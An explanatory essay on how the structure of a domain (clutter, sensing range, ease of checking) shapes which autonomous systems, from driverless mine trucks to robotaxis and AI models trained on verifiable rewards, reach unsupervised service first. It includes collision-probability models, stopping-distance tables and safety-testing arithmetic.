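# How the structure of a domain shapes which autonomous AI uses arrive first

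## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Autonomous systems are machines or programs that sense, decide and act toward a goal without a person directing each step. They have come into regular use years earlier in some settings than in others, for example in closed mines before city centres. At the Roy Hill mine in Australia, 78 driverless trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Driverless mine trucks keep to defined routes inside geofenced areas (zones with a digital boundary) and follow fixed traffic rules, according to the mining trade publication Skillings. A driverless car in a city centre shares open streets with cyclists, delivery vans and pedestrians, and its software has to predict what each of them will do next.

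The general claim behind this contrast is that autonomous systems arrive first in domains with modest sensing demands, little clutter and easy checking. Sensing demands are how far, how fast and how reliably a system must perceive its surroundings to act safely. Clutter is the density of obstacles, moving agents and confusable objects that the system must tell apart or avoid. Ease of checking is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can tell whether a single output or action was right. A domain that does well on these counts has high environmental tractability, meaning that its surroundings make autonomy easy. If the claim is true, a forecaster can use these features to estimate roughly how soon a domain that nobody has automated yet will be automated relative to others.

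### What counts as autonomous, and as arrived

*Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to reach a set of goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in its environment. A thermostat acts without a person directing it, but few engineers would call it autonomous. It does not adapt in this sense, because it switches between two modes at fixed temperatures and its one reading needs no interpretation.

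A second way to classify systems is by the role people play in operating them. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), set out the usual scheme. A human is in the loop if the system needs human input at some stage of the task, on the loop if the system runs by itself while someone supervises and can step in, and out of the loop if nobody can intervene. The study also argues that autonomy belongs to functions more than to whole machines. For example, an aircraft may navigate by itself while a person picks its targets.

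In this claim, arrival means unsupervised service, which is regular productive use with no person watching each action in real time. This rules out demonstrations, cars with a safety driver behind the wheel, and software whose user reads every output before acting on it. A system with a control room can still qualify. The New South Wales government guideline *Autonomous mobile mining plant*, from NSW Resources, adopts an international standard under which a mining machine is in "autonomous mode" when it performs all its safety-critical and mining functions without operator interaction, though someone may still give it a destination.

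Engineers call the stated conditions within which a system should function its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, mentions restrictions on geography, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The draft United Nations rules on driverless vehicles required manufacturers to describe these conditions, including speed limits, lighting and other road users, according to *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. Mines have a close counterpart, the "autonomous operating zone". Only a car at level 5, the top of the industry's automation scale, has an unlimited domain, as iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* notes.

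Autonomous driving never arrives on all roads at once. A company starts with certain streets, hours and weather conditions. A test of the claim should therefore compare one operational design domain with another.

Stakes are separate from tractability. They are the size of the harm if the system errs, including whether anyone can undo it. A loaded haul truck and a taxi can both kill people, but the truck passes far fewer of them. High stakes also increase the demand for assurance, meaning evidence that a whole system fails rarely enough to deserve trust. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem.

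### The properties of an environment

The standard terms for describing easy and hard environments come from a textbook chapter, Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents*. An environment is fully observable if the agent's sensors detect everything relevant to the choice of action, and partially observable if they miss some of it. It is deterministic if the present state and the agent's action together fix the next state, and stochastic (random) otherwise. Decisions affect later decisions in a sequential environment but not in an episodic one. A static environment stays the same while the agent deliberates, whereas a dynamic one keeps changing. States and actions may be discrete, like chess moves, or continuous, like steering angles. The agent may be alone or among others, who may cooperate or compete. The designer may or may not know how the environment works.

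Russell and Norvig rate a number of tasks on these properties, among them the following.

| Task | Observable | Agents | Outcome | Decisions | Surroundings | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword puzzle | Fully | Single | Deterministic | Sequential | Static | Discrete |
| Part-picking robot | Partially | Single | Stochastic | Episodic | Dynamic | Continuous |
| Refinery controller | Partially | Single | Stochastic | Sequential | Dynamic | Continuous |
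| Medical diagnosis | Partially | Single | Stochastic | Sequential | Dynamic | Continuous |
| Taxi driving | Partially | Multiple | Stochastic | Sequential | Dynamic | Continuous |

Taxi driving is rated hard in every column, though the driver mostly knows the rules of the road. The refinery and medical diagnosis have identical ratings, and the taxi differs from them in only one column. Yet few people would expect a refinery controller and an automated doctor to reach unsupervised service in the same year. Yes-or-no properties explain why a crossword is easier than a taxi ride, but they cannot rank the harder domains. That requires measuring how much is hidden and how fast things change.

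Boulanin and Verbruggen adapted this vocabulary in 2017 for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons. They asked whether an environment is observable, well understood, static and deterministic. They also asked whether it is structured (like a factory floor), cluttered, or adversarial (containing people who actively try to defeat the system), properties that Russell and Norvig do not list under those names. These properties all affect whether a programmer can model the environment in advance, either with an explicit map or with rules about how things there behave. Less predictable environments are harder to model and carry a greater risk of a "corner case", a situation the model left out.

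Their worked example is navigation, which they call comparatively easy in the air and underwater because both domains are generally uncluttered and engineers understand the physics well. Land is harder because the terrain varies, there are many kinds of obstacle, and other agents may act unpredictably. On land, they class factories, airport tarmac and motorways as relatively easy and city centres as hard.

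A domain with little clutter can still be hard to sense. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables on inspection missions. It meets few obstacles, but it has no satellite positioning, relies on sonar, receives updates slowly and drifts in currents that its designers can only partly predict. So a forecaster who scores "underwater" as easy because of its low clutter will expect autonomy there earlier than one who scores it as hard because of its poor sensing, and both can cite good engineering reasons.

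Boulanin and Verbruggen distinguish the complexity of the environment from the complexity of the task. They consider a task complex when nobody can define it precisely, when its outcome is hard to measure, when it takes a long chain of decisions with many options at each step, or when it involves dealing with other agents. Their example of an outcome that is hard to measure is the legal duty of proportionality in attack, which requires a qualitative judgement. The distinction complicates the claim because clutter and sensing demands are features of the environment, while ease of checking depends largely on the task. For example, people can work in a quiet, empty office on something whose quality nobody can judge for years.

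An older scheme for unmanned vehicles, called ALFUS, also separates the two. *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (Cunnington, White and de Mel, 2019) describes how it scores mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from humans from 0 to 3 each, then adds the scores. Testing the claim requires the separate scores, because a vehicle that does a hard job in an empty desert and one that does a simple job in a crowded street can get the same total.

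Part of the 2017 reasoning is now dated. It relies on the programmer's ability to write down a model of the world, and Boulanin and Verbruggen noted even then that machine learning loosens this requirement, since a program that learns from examples does not need anyone to spell out the problem or the solution. A system trained on enough recorded driving may be able to handle a city centre that nobody could describe in rules. Clutter could still matter because cluttered places produce more rare events, and so fewer examples of each. But that link is weaker than the original one and may not produce the same order of arrival.

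### A test by order of arrival

The claim is about the order in which domains reach unsupervised service, so the natural test is to predict that order and compare it with what happens. A researcher could rate a set of domains on sensing, clutter and checking, then use the ratings to write down the expected order in advance. A match would support the claim, while hard domains reaching unsupervised service before easy ones would be evidence against it.

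A correct prediction of the order in which domains arrive is stronger evidence when the ranking includes more domains. If *n* domains arrive at different times, a pure guess gets the whole order right with probability 1/*n*!, which is one in two for two domains, one in 24 for four and one in 120 for five. The mine and the city centre are only two domains, so a guess had an even chance of ordering them correctly. For longer lists, requiring a perfect order is too strict, and a fairer measure is the share of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs that arrived in the predicted order. Guessing gets about half of them right. This measure still overstates the evidence for the claim if the domains share their technology, because trucks in coal mines and trucks in quarries, for example, are close to being one observation.

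An easy domain that has not been automated is also weak evidence against the claim if nobody wants the service. Sifakis compares five systems (a thermostat, an automatic train shuttle, a chess robot, a football-playing robot and a self-driving car) and judges the car's control problem to be by far the hardest. Yet robotaxis are in commercial service while robot football remains largely a research contest, probably because people pay for taxi rides. A fair test therefore compares domains where someone stands to gain from automation.

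In *Dimensions of Complexity of Intelligent Agents*, Poole and Mackworth explain the history of artificial intelligence as a series of simplifying assumptions about agents and their environments, with a simple case and progressively harder ones along each dimension. This supports the idea that researchers solve easy environments first, but people may not put the solutions to use in the same order.

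### Rating a domain after the fact

The biggest threat to any such test is hindsight. Once machines work well in a domain, it starts to look easy, and the claim that easy domains come first becomes impossible to refute.

A rater who already knows how well computers perform in a domain can easily describe the domain to fit that result. Chess looks easy because the board is fully observable and the rules are fixed, but it also looks hard because a table of correct replies to every possible sequence of positions would need at least 10^150 entries, by Russell and Norvig's estimate. A rater who knows that computers beat grandmasters will choose the first description. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that several of their own ratings depend on how the task is defined. Medical diagnosis is episodic if the task is to name a disease from a list of symptoms, and sequential if it includes ordering tests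 and following the patient through treatment.

People also change the surroundings. "The more restricted the environment, the easier the design problem," Russell and Norvig write, and companies act on this. The mine is easier to automate partly because its operator made it so, and that work is never quite finished. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the Western Australian safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night shift on which a control room operator sent a driverless truck through a right turn at an intersection that was in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of a manned water cart coming the other way did not know the truck's path, and the two vehicles collided. In its code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, the regulator warns that combining autonomous with manned mining can add risks beyond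 those of conventional mining. If a company clears and maps a site because it has decided to automate, the site's ease is a result of that decision, not its cause. The rating has to describe the site as it was before the conversion, or else include the cost of converting it.

Dated statements are the best protection against hindsight, provided that they came before the outcome. Nordqvist (2026), in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*, suggests that mines will get there before public roads, but this is closer to a report than a forecast, because a single Chinese company already had more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 mines and quarries by then. The SIPRI passage of 2017 is only partly a forecast. It put the motorway ahead of the city centre when neither had a driverless service open to the public, but it also put the air ahead of the land when aircraft had already flown on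 autopilot for decades. Russell and Norvig rated taxi driving as nearly the hardest case when an automated taxi was still "somewhat beyond the capabilities of existing technology". The later arrival of robotaxis does not refute that rating, and it would count against the claim only if easier domains with willing buyers still had no autonomous systems.

### Rival predictors

Even if a ranking made in good faith proves correct, other features of the domains could have produced the same order.

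The order in which autonomous uses arrive might depend on the stakes, with operators automating first where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. It might depend on labour costs, since Boulanin and Verbruggen list savings on manpower among the motives for military autonomy, and remote mines struggle to find workers. Law might hold back domains that are technically ready. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving only in 2026, a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed. Available data might matter more than clutter, because learning systems need large numbers of real examples. Tasks that are harder for humans might even be automated earlier, if Moravec's paradox is a good guide. Roboticists use that name for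 the observation that computers reach adult level at draughts more easily than they acquire a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

The mine scores well on nearly all of these predictors. Few bystanders are at risk, drivers are scarce, and one company controls the land and sets the traffic rules. We therefore can't tell which feature explains why automation arrived early there. Cases where the predictors point to different outcomes are more informative. For example, an airliner at cruising altitude has almost nothing around it to hit, several hundred people on board, and two pilots in the cockpit.

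## Theory: clutter, speed and sensing range

Clutter and sensing range limit how fast any vehicle can travel safely, whether a person or a computer steers it. Short calculations can estimate some of these limits and how much an emptier domain helps. Emptier domains often require a longer sensing range, because vehicles tend to go fast where there is little in the way, and a fast vehicle has to see a long way ahead.

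### The chance of a clear path

Suppose a vehicle drives straight ahead, without steering, through a flat forest of randomly scattered trees. Let ρ be the number of trees per square metre and R the radius of a tree plus the radius of the vehicle. The vehicle travels a distance L safely if no tree has its centre within R of the vehicle's path. The area that must be free of tree centres is a strip 2R wide with a half-disc at each end, which measures 2RL + πR².

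"At random" has a precise meaning here. In a Poisson forest, the expected number of trees in a patch is the density times the area, and the trees in one patch give no information about those in another. The probability that a patch is empty is then e raised to minus the expected number of trees:

P(clear) = exp(−ρ(2RL + πR²))

*Limit Theorems and Optimal Policies for Flock Flight through Poisson Forests* (Varshney, 2026) uses this formula for straight corridors. Over long distances the half-discs hardly matter. With 0.05 trees per square metre (one per 20 m²) and a combined radius of 0.5 m, a 100 m path sweeps out about 100 m², which contains five trees on average. The chance that the path is clear is exp(−5), or about 0.7%.

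Halving the density of clutter raises the chance of a clear path twelvefold, to exp(−2.5), or about 8%. Doubling either the density or the length of the path would instead reduce the chance to about one in 22,000. For a vehicle that can't steer, small differences in clutter between two domains therefore cause large differences in failure rate, especially on long trips.

### A speed limit for vehicles that steer

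Karaman and Frazzoli (2012), in *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*, modelled a bird that can steer. It flies forward at constant speed and can move sideways up to a maximum speed. Only the ratio of the two speeds, ν, matters. They assumed the bird knows the position and size of every tree in an endless forest.

They proved that above a critical speed, the bird will eventually hit a tree with probability one, however it plans its route. Below that speed, at least one endless collision-free path exists with probability one, though the bird may have to choose its starting point.

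The change is abrupt for two reasons. First, the forest is "ergodic", which roughly means that it has the same statistics everywhere and that distant parts are almost independent, so the probability that an endless safe path exists must be either zero or one. Second, a slower bird can fly any path that a faster bird can, so this probability never increases with speed. It must therefore drop from one to zero at a single speed.

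Nobody has an exact formula for the critical speed, but Karaman and Frazzoli derived bounds for a Poisson forest with equal-sized trees. For the lower bound, they laid a lattice of zigzag routes over the forest and worked out when enough of its cells are free of trees for an endless route to exist. For the upper bound, they considered the region in front of each tree from which the bird can no longer avoid it. This "shadow" is roughly νR long, so a bird flying ten times as fast forward as it can move sideways must start dodging about 5 m before a tree with a combined radius of 0.5 m. Two neighbouring trees can create a further shadow, where the bird could miss either tree but not both. Above the critical speed, these shadows cover the whole forest.

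For a fast bird, the bounds are approximately

- a safe path exists if ν < 0.14/(ρR²);
- no safe path exists if ν > 4.4/(ρR²).

In the forest of the earlier example, ρR² is 0.0125, so the bird can fly forever at up to about 11 times its sideways speed and is certain to crash eventually above about 350 times that speed. In simulated forests with about 50,000 trees each, Karaman and Frazzoli found a rapid change between the two bounds, as the theorem predicts.

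Halving the density doubles both bounds, a much smaller effect than the twelvefold change for the vehicle that couldn't steer. A bird that steers can fly forever in a forest where barely one straight 100 m path in 150 is clear. A controller that steers well therefore makes clutter matter less, but it cannot remove the speed limit.

The limit also depends on the vehicle. Choudhury, Scherer and Bagnell, in *Theoretical Limits of Speed and Resolution for Kinodynamic Planning*, considered a forest with 0.03 trees per square metre, each with a radius of 1 m. A vehicle that can move sideways at 1 m/s has a guaranteed path at speeds up to 4.58 m/s. For one that has to turn in curves, at no more than about 30 degrees per second, the guarantee holds only up to 2.94 m/s. They also showed that a planner can lose the guarantee by searching too coarsely, even when the vehicle is slow enough. A rating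 of how hard a domain is should therefore account for the vehicle as well as its surroundings.

Real surroundings differ from this forest in ways that affect the result. Karaman and Frazzoli cite a finding that about 30% of forest inventory plots in Finland fit a Poisson pattern; the rest may not. They also show that the theorem fails if a coin toss decides whether the whole forest is sparse or dense, because at some speeds the chance that a safe path exists is then neither zero nor one. A street that is empty on some days and packed on others is a little like this, and its average density would be a poor guide to conditions on either kind of day.

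Trips are also finite, and Varshney shows that a bird may be able to cross a belt of forest at a speed at which it would eventually crash in an endless one. But if the birds must stay within a strip of fixed width, a long enough forest blocks every route in his model, however sparse the trees. Roads and railways are narrow strips of this kind, so their operators have to keep them clear rather than rely on vehicles finding a way round.

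### How far ahead a vehicle must see

The bird in Karaman and Frazzoli's model knows where every tree is. They note that if it could see only nearby trees, there might be a safe path that no planner could follow. Limited sensing can therefore lower the speed limit but not raise it.

The cautious rule is to travel slowly enough to stop within the distance one can see. Frazzoli told MIT News, in *Speed limit for birds*, that a drone that sees five metres ahead must fly slowly enough to stop within that distance. He conjectured that goshawks fly faster than this rule allows by judging how dense the trees are and trusting that another opening will appear, as off-piste skiers do. This strategy risks finding no opening, which is hard to justify for a vehicle that carries passengers or shares a road.

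The cautious rule leads to a simple formula. A vehicle with speed *v* travels *vt* during its reaction time *t*. If it then brakes with constant deceleration *a*, it stops after *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/2*a*. The total stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

The table applies this to a truck on a motorway and a car on a city street. Each of the last two rows changes one assumption about the truck.

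| Vehicle | Speed | Reaction time | Deceleration | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City car | 11.2 m/s (40 km/h) | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 5.6 m | 10.5 m | 16 m |
| Motorway truck | 29 m/s (104 km/h) | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 14.5 m | 140 m | 155 m |
| Truck with faster reactions | 29 m/s | 0.25 s | 3 m/s² | 7 m | 140 m | 147 m |
| Truck with the car's brakes | 29 m/s | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 14.5 m | 70 m | 85 m |

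The truck needs almost ten times as much distance as the car. Most of the difference comes from the squared speed and the rest from weaker braking. Halving the truck's reaction time saves only about 7 m, so a faster computer helps little, and the truck needs sensors with a longer range.

The same pattern holds for small drones that dodge obstacles instead of stopping. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, calculated the top speed at which a drone can still avoid a stationary obstacle. With a sensing range of 2 m, cutting the sensor's delay from 26 to 7 milliseconds raises this speed only from 3.38 to 3.49 m/s, while extending the range to 8 m quadruples it. Agility also helps, since five times the sideways acceleration roughly doubles the speed. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021), the theoretical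 top speed also depends on sensing range and on sensor and processing delays.

Long range makes the rest of the perception problem harder too. According to Kelly (1994), in *A Partial Analysis of the High Speed Autonomous Navigation Problem*, a fast vehicle can guarantee its own safety only if it resolves the smallest dangerous obstacle, processes data at a rate that matches its speed, responds in time and keeps an accurate model of its surroundings. He found that the computing power needed to do all this grows faster than in proportion to speed, so a vehicle with a fixed computer has to trade speed against resolution or reliability. Computers have improved enormously since 1994, but distant objects still appear just as small. An object half a metre wide spans about 1.8 degrees at 16 m and less than 0.2 degrees at 155 m, where it covers roughly a ninetieth as many pixels in the same camera.

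### Low clutter with long range

A motorway has no cyclists or pedestrians, and nearly everything on it moves in the same direction. If clutter matters most, driverless vehicles should therefore appear on motorways before city centres, as Boulanin and Verbruggen's ranking suggests, but if sensing range matters most, they should appear in city centres first. The calculation gives no reason to prefer either forecast, so the order in which driverless trucks and robotaxis entered service is a useful test.

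One way to combine the two features is to multiply the number of objects per metre of road by the stopping distance, which gives the number of objects a vehicle has to deal with at once. If a city street has ten times as many objects per metre as a motorway, but a motorway truck needs about ten times as far to stop as a city car, the two vehicles face about the same number. This count doesn't settle which has the harder task, because the truck has to recognise objects when they look much smaller, while the car has to cope with a wider variety, many of which can change direction within a step or two.

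The truck could also change lanes, which may take less distance than stopping. But it would first have to check that the next lane is free, so clutter matters again.

Open air is a more extreme case. It has very little clutter, but another aircraft can approach fast and looks tiny for most of that time. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), a paper on a camera-based system that helps drones avoid other aircraft, reports that the system can reliably track a six-rotor drone from 287 m and a larger aircraft that takes off vertically from 525 m, the distances at which each reaches the minimum image width of 14 pixels. In a head-on approach, these distances leave about 14 and 13 seconds to react. The larger aircraft can be tracked from almost twice as far but leaves less time because the gap closes faster. Thirteen seconds is far more than a city car needs to stop, but the system has to detect the larger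 aircraft at more than thirty times the car's stopping distance.

Uncluttered domains tend to require long sensing range mainly because people choose to travel fast in them. A truck that could detect obstacles only 16 m ahead would be safe on a motorway at about 8 m/s, or 30 km/h. The motorway would be no more cluttered at that speed, but few hauliers would want such a slow truck.

### What the forest model omits

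In Mandaokar and Rinner's formula, an obstacle moving towards a vehicle reduces the vehicle's safe speed by the obstacle's own speed. For example, a drone with an 8 m sensing range, 0.8 m of required clearance, a delay of 15 milliseconds and 10 m/s² of sideways acceleration could fly at about 17 m/s towards a stationary object such as a tree, but at only about 7 m/s towards an object approaching at 10 m/s.

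That formula assumes that the obstacle keeps a steady course, but people and other vehicles can change course, sometimes in response to what the autonomous vehicle does. Sifakis divides the changes in an environment into those the agent controls and those it doesn't. A safe plan has to avoid every bad state whatever the uncontrolled changes are. An algorithm can find such a plan, or show that none exists, if the environment is small and fully specified. In a complex environment, there is no guarantee that a safe plan exists, so in practice the system plans a limited time ahead and uses rules of thumb.

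If five road users near a car can each brake, continue or turn, there are 243 possible combinations of actions for the next moment and 59,049 for the next two. A good predictor can ignore many of these because they are so unlikely. Unlike trees, most road users also try to avoid collisions, which makes the task easier. How interaction affects difficulty therefore depends on how predictable and cooperative the other road users are, which density does not measure.

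The theory also omits rare events. If a fallen load or a broken-down vehicle blocks a motorway lane once every 10,000 km (an invented figure), the same exponential formula gives a 100 km trip a 99% chance of meeting none. But a fleet that drives a million kilometres will meet about a hundred. Each truck needs its full 155 m of vision for those cases, even though the vehicles ahead are usually moving and leave it more room. So a motorway's low average clutter does little to reduce the sensor range a truck needs.

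*On Sensing, Agility, and Computation Requirements for a Data-gathering Agile Robotic Vehicle* (2017) analyzes a robot that collects rewards of random size as it travels *n* steps. If very large rewards are sufficiently rare (a "light-tailed" distribution), the robot does almost as well as one with unlimited vision when it can see a number of steps ahead proportional to log *n*. A journey of a million steps then requires seeing only twice as far as a journey of a thousand. If a few huge rewards make up much of the total (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), the robot does much worse unless it can see nearly the whole route. The theorem is about rewards, so applying it to hazards is only an analogy, but it suggests that two domains with the same average clutter could differ greatly in the sensing they require if one has more extreme events.

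An adversary can choose where to put obstacles. A piece of the original forest 100 m long and 50 m wide has about 250 trees. Each tree blocks a width of 1 m, so an adversary could close off the piece by lining up 50 of them across it. Average density is therefore almost useless for judging safety when there is an adversary. The adversary may also block a clear path after the vehicle has planned its route.

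Arrangement can also help. An orchard with rows 10 m apart and a tree every 2 m along each row has the same density as the random forest, but a vehicle driving between the rows has no trees in its path, whatever its speed. Operators who mark out lanes in a mine or a warehouse get the same benefit without removing any objects. A forecaster who measures only objects per square metre would miss this benefit.

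### Why the theory gives no dates

These limits apply to people as well as machines. People already drive trucks at 29 m/s on motorways and taxis in city centres, so neither limit rules out automation in either place. The formulas show what a machine needs to match a driver, such as a 155 m view, but we can't use them to predict when engineers will build a sensor and software that provide it reliably, because they don't include a rate of technical progress.

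The theory also omits cost and demand. A sensor with a 155 m range might be cheap or far too expensive. Slowing down nearly always solves the technical problem of clutter, but its commercial value depends on what customers will pay for a slow service. They may pay for a delivery robot that moves at walking pace but not for a truck that travels the motorway at 30 km/h. Steven LaValle, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who did not take part in the forest research, told MIT News that engineers could design a robot for 95% of the critical speed and use much simpler and safer strategies. Operators would have to decide on business grounds how much speed to give up for simplicity.

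Under the theory, all else equal, a vehicle should fail more often as clutter increases and should have to slow down as its view gets shorter. Researchers can test both predictions directly. The formulas are less useful for work in which failure is hard to recognise, because they treat failure as a collision. Collisions are usually obvious at once, while a wrong medical diagnosis may go unnoticed for months.

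## Theory: why tasks that are easy to check come first

The order in which machines take over tasks could depend partly on how easily people can recognise a failure, because developers and operators rely on checks at three points. During training, the system learns from checks which of its attempts worked. Before deployment, checks help show that the system rarely fails. During use, a check can stop a bad action before it takes effect. Some tasks are easy to check at one point and hard at another. For example, anyone can see that a car has crashed, but showing that a car rarely crashes takes a great deal of driving.

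### Training: checks as rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a score (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For language models, the reward at first came mostly from a second model that had learned to imitate people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checking program supplies the reward instead. As *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model writes several candidate answers to a question, and the program gives each a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if not. An update then makes the correct answers more likely and the others less likely.

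*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a common version of the method that compares each of a model's answers with its other answers to the same question. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So even a perfect pass-or-fail check doesn't help a model learn a task it never gets right.

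Training a model requires checking a huge number of its answers. If the model writes a million answers and a program takes one second to check each, a thousand processors can check them all in about 17 minutes. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need about 83 working years.

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this into a general principle. According to "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

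- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

A Sudoku puzzle meets at least the first four criteria. A new diet fails the second because it takes a moment to propose but years to test.

Some tasks are mathematically easier to check than to solve. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) notes that the time needed to solve a Sudoku grows exponentially with its size, while the time needed to check a solution grows far more slowly. For other tasks, such as Wei's example of adding two 900-digit numbers, checking the answer takes about as much work as finding it.

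People can also create the gap by making a task easier to check. Wei points out that a competition problem becomes trivial to check once someone has written an answer key, and that good test cases save programmers the tedious work of reading code. Ease of checking is therefore partly the result of investment, like the mine operator's cleared and mapped site, and it poses the same problem of hindsight.

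The rapid progress of AI in mathematics and coding fits the law. Wei also observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This supports the law less than it seems to because, as he notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore include almost no hard-to-check tasks, so they can't show that such tasks take AI longer to solve.

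Robots are a better comparison, because their developers also want rewards that take little effort to produce, but have trouble getting them. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of checking robot behaviour. A robot often has to infer from imperfect sensors whether it has succeeded, and each trial takes time on a physical machine. A single wrong movement can also break the hardware, so the check may have to happen before the task is finished. The survey found that when checks took less effort and could be made more often, a high score was weaker evidence about the task. Human judgements were the most direct measure but took the most effort, while signals from inside the robot's own software took almost none but reflected the software more than the result.

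### Assurance: showing that failures are rare

A system that has learned a task still has to earn trust. Suppose a car has fatal crashes at an average rate of λ per mile, independently of one another. By the same exponential formula that gave the chance of a clear path through a forest, the probability of no fatal crash in *n* miles is e raised to the power −λ*n*. If a car has driven *n* miles without one, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below λ when a car with rate λ would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so:

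exp(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied this reasoning to American roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3.0 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

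The paper also gives the distances for injuries and crashes, and for two more demanding goals. The times in brackets are for the same fleet.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Measure a rate like human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
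| Detect a 20% improvement on human drivers, with 80% probability | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The most serious failures take the longest to rule out because they are the rarest. A larger fleet would shorten the wait, but once the fleet is large enough, testing it amounts to deploying it. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that collecting enough real-world data means running unverified systems for a long time. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, built up much of its driverless mileage in commercial service.

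Software is much easier to test. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. If a program passes about three million tests on random inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one such input in a million. At a thousand tests per second, this takes 50 minutes, and failures during the test harm nobody. The result holds only if the test inputs resemble those the program will receive in use.

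A machine-checked proof needs no sampling, because a program verifies every logical step and one successful run covers every case in the theorem. But as Gupta and Joshi note, the proof checker Lean certifies only the formal statement, which may not express what its author meant. Leahy and colleagues add that for a robot or a car, engineers often have to prove things about a simplified model of the system and its surroundings, and that model cannot include hazards nobody has thought of.

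One objection to the RAND calculation is that it treats the car as a black box. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that nobody would build a car without extensive precautions, so the test driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that their car has half the human death rate and a 10% chance that it has ten times that rate. After 30 million miles without a death, the chance that they have built the dangerous car falls to 0.5%. If the dangerous car would instead have twice the human death rate, the same driving reduces its probability only from 10% to about 6%. Prior evidence can therefore greatly shorten a test meant to rule out terrible systems, but it helps much less in ruling out slightly bad ones.

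Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers also need other methods, such as simulation and focused testing of components, and that some uncertainty will remain even then.

### Use: catching errors before they do harm

An operator can tolerate an unreliable system if something catches its errors in time. Suppose each task brings in 10, and the system makes a harmful error on 2% of tasks. Checking a task costs 4, and a caught error does no harm. The table shows the average profit per task.

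| | Harm of 50 per error | Harm of 50,000 per error |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1,000 = −990 |
| Check that catches 99% of errors | 10 − 4 − 0.01 = 5.99 | 10 − 4 − 10 = −4 |
| Check that catches 99.9% of errors | 10 − 4 − 0.001 ≈ 6 | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 |

When errors do little harm, the operator does best to skip the check. When they do great harm, the operator needs a check that catches at least 99.4% of them to break even. If the harm were ten times larger still, the check would have to catch at least 99.94%. So ease of checking during use should have little effect on when low-stakes tasks are automated and a large effect on when high-stakes ones are.

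The operator also has to know that the check is this good. By the assurance formula, the check must catch about 3,000 known errors without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. At an error rate of 2%, it takes about 150,000 tasks to produce that many errors, unless someone plants them.

How long a check takes also matters. A payment can wait an hour for approval, but a truck moving at 29 m/s travels 58 m during a two-second check, which would add more than a third to its 155 m stopping distance. A service can run unsupervised only if its checks are automatic or humans check only a sample.

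### The economics of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a model of the whole economy around the difference between the cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is

c = w × t / S

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time until the truth comes out, and *S* is the checker's experience. The delay *t* is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment in a start-up. It raises the cost even if the inspection itself is short, because the checker remains responsible for the outcome until the truth is known. More experience lowers the cost unless experts' wages rise faster than their skill.

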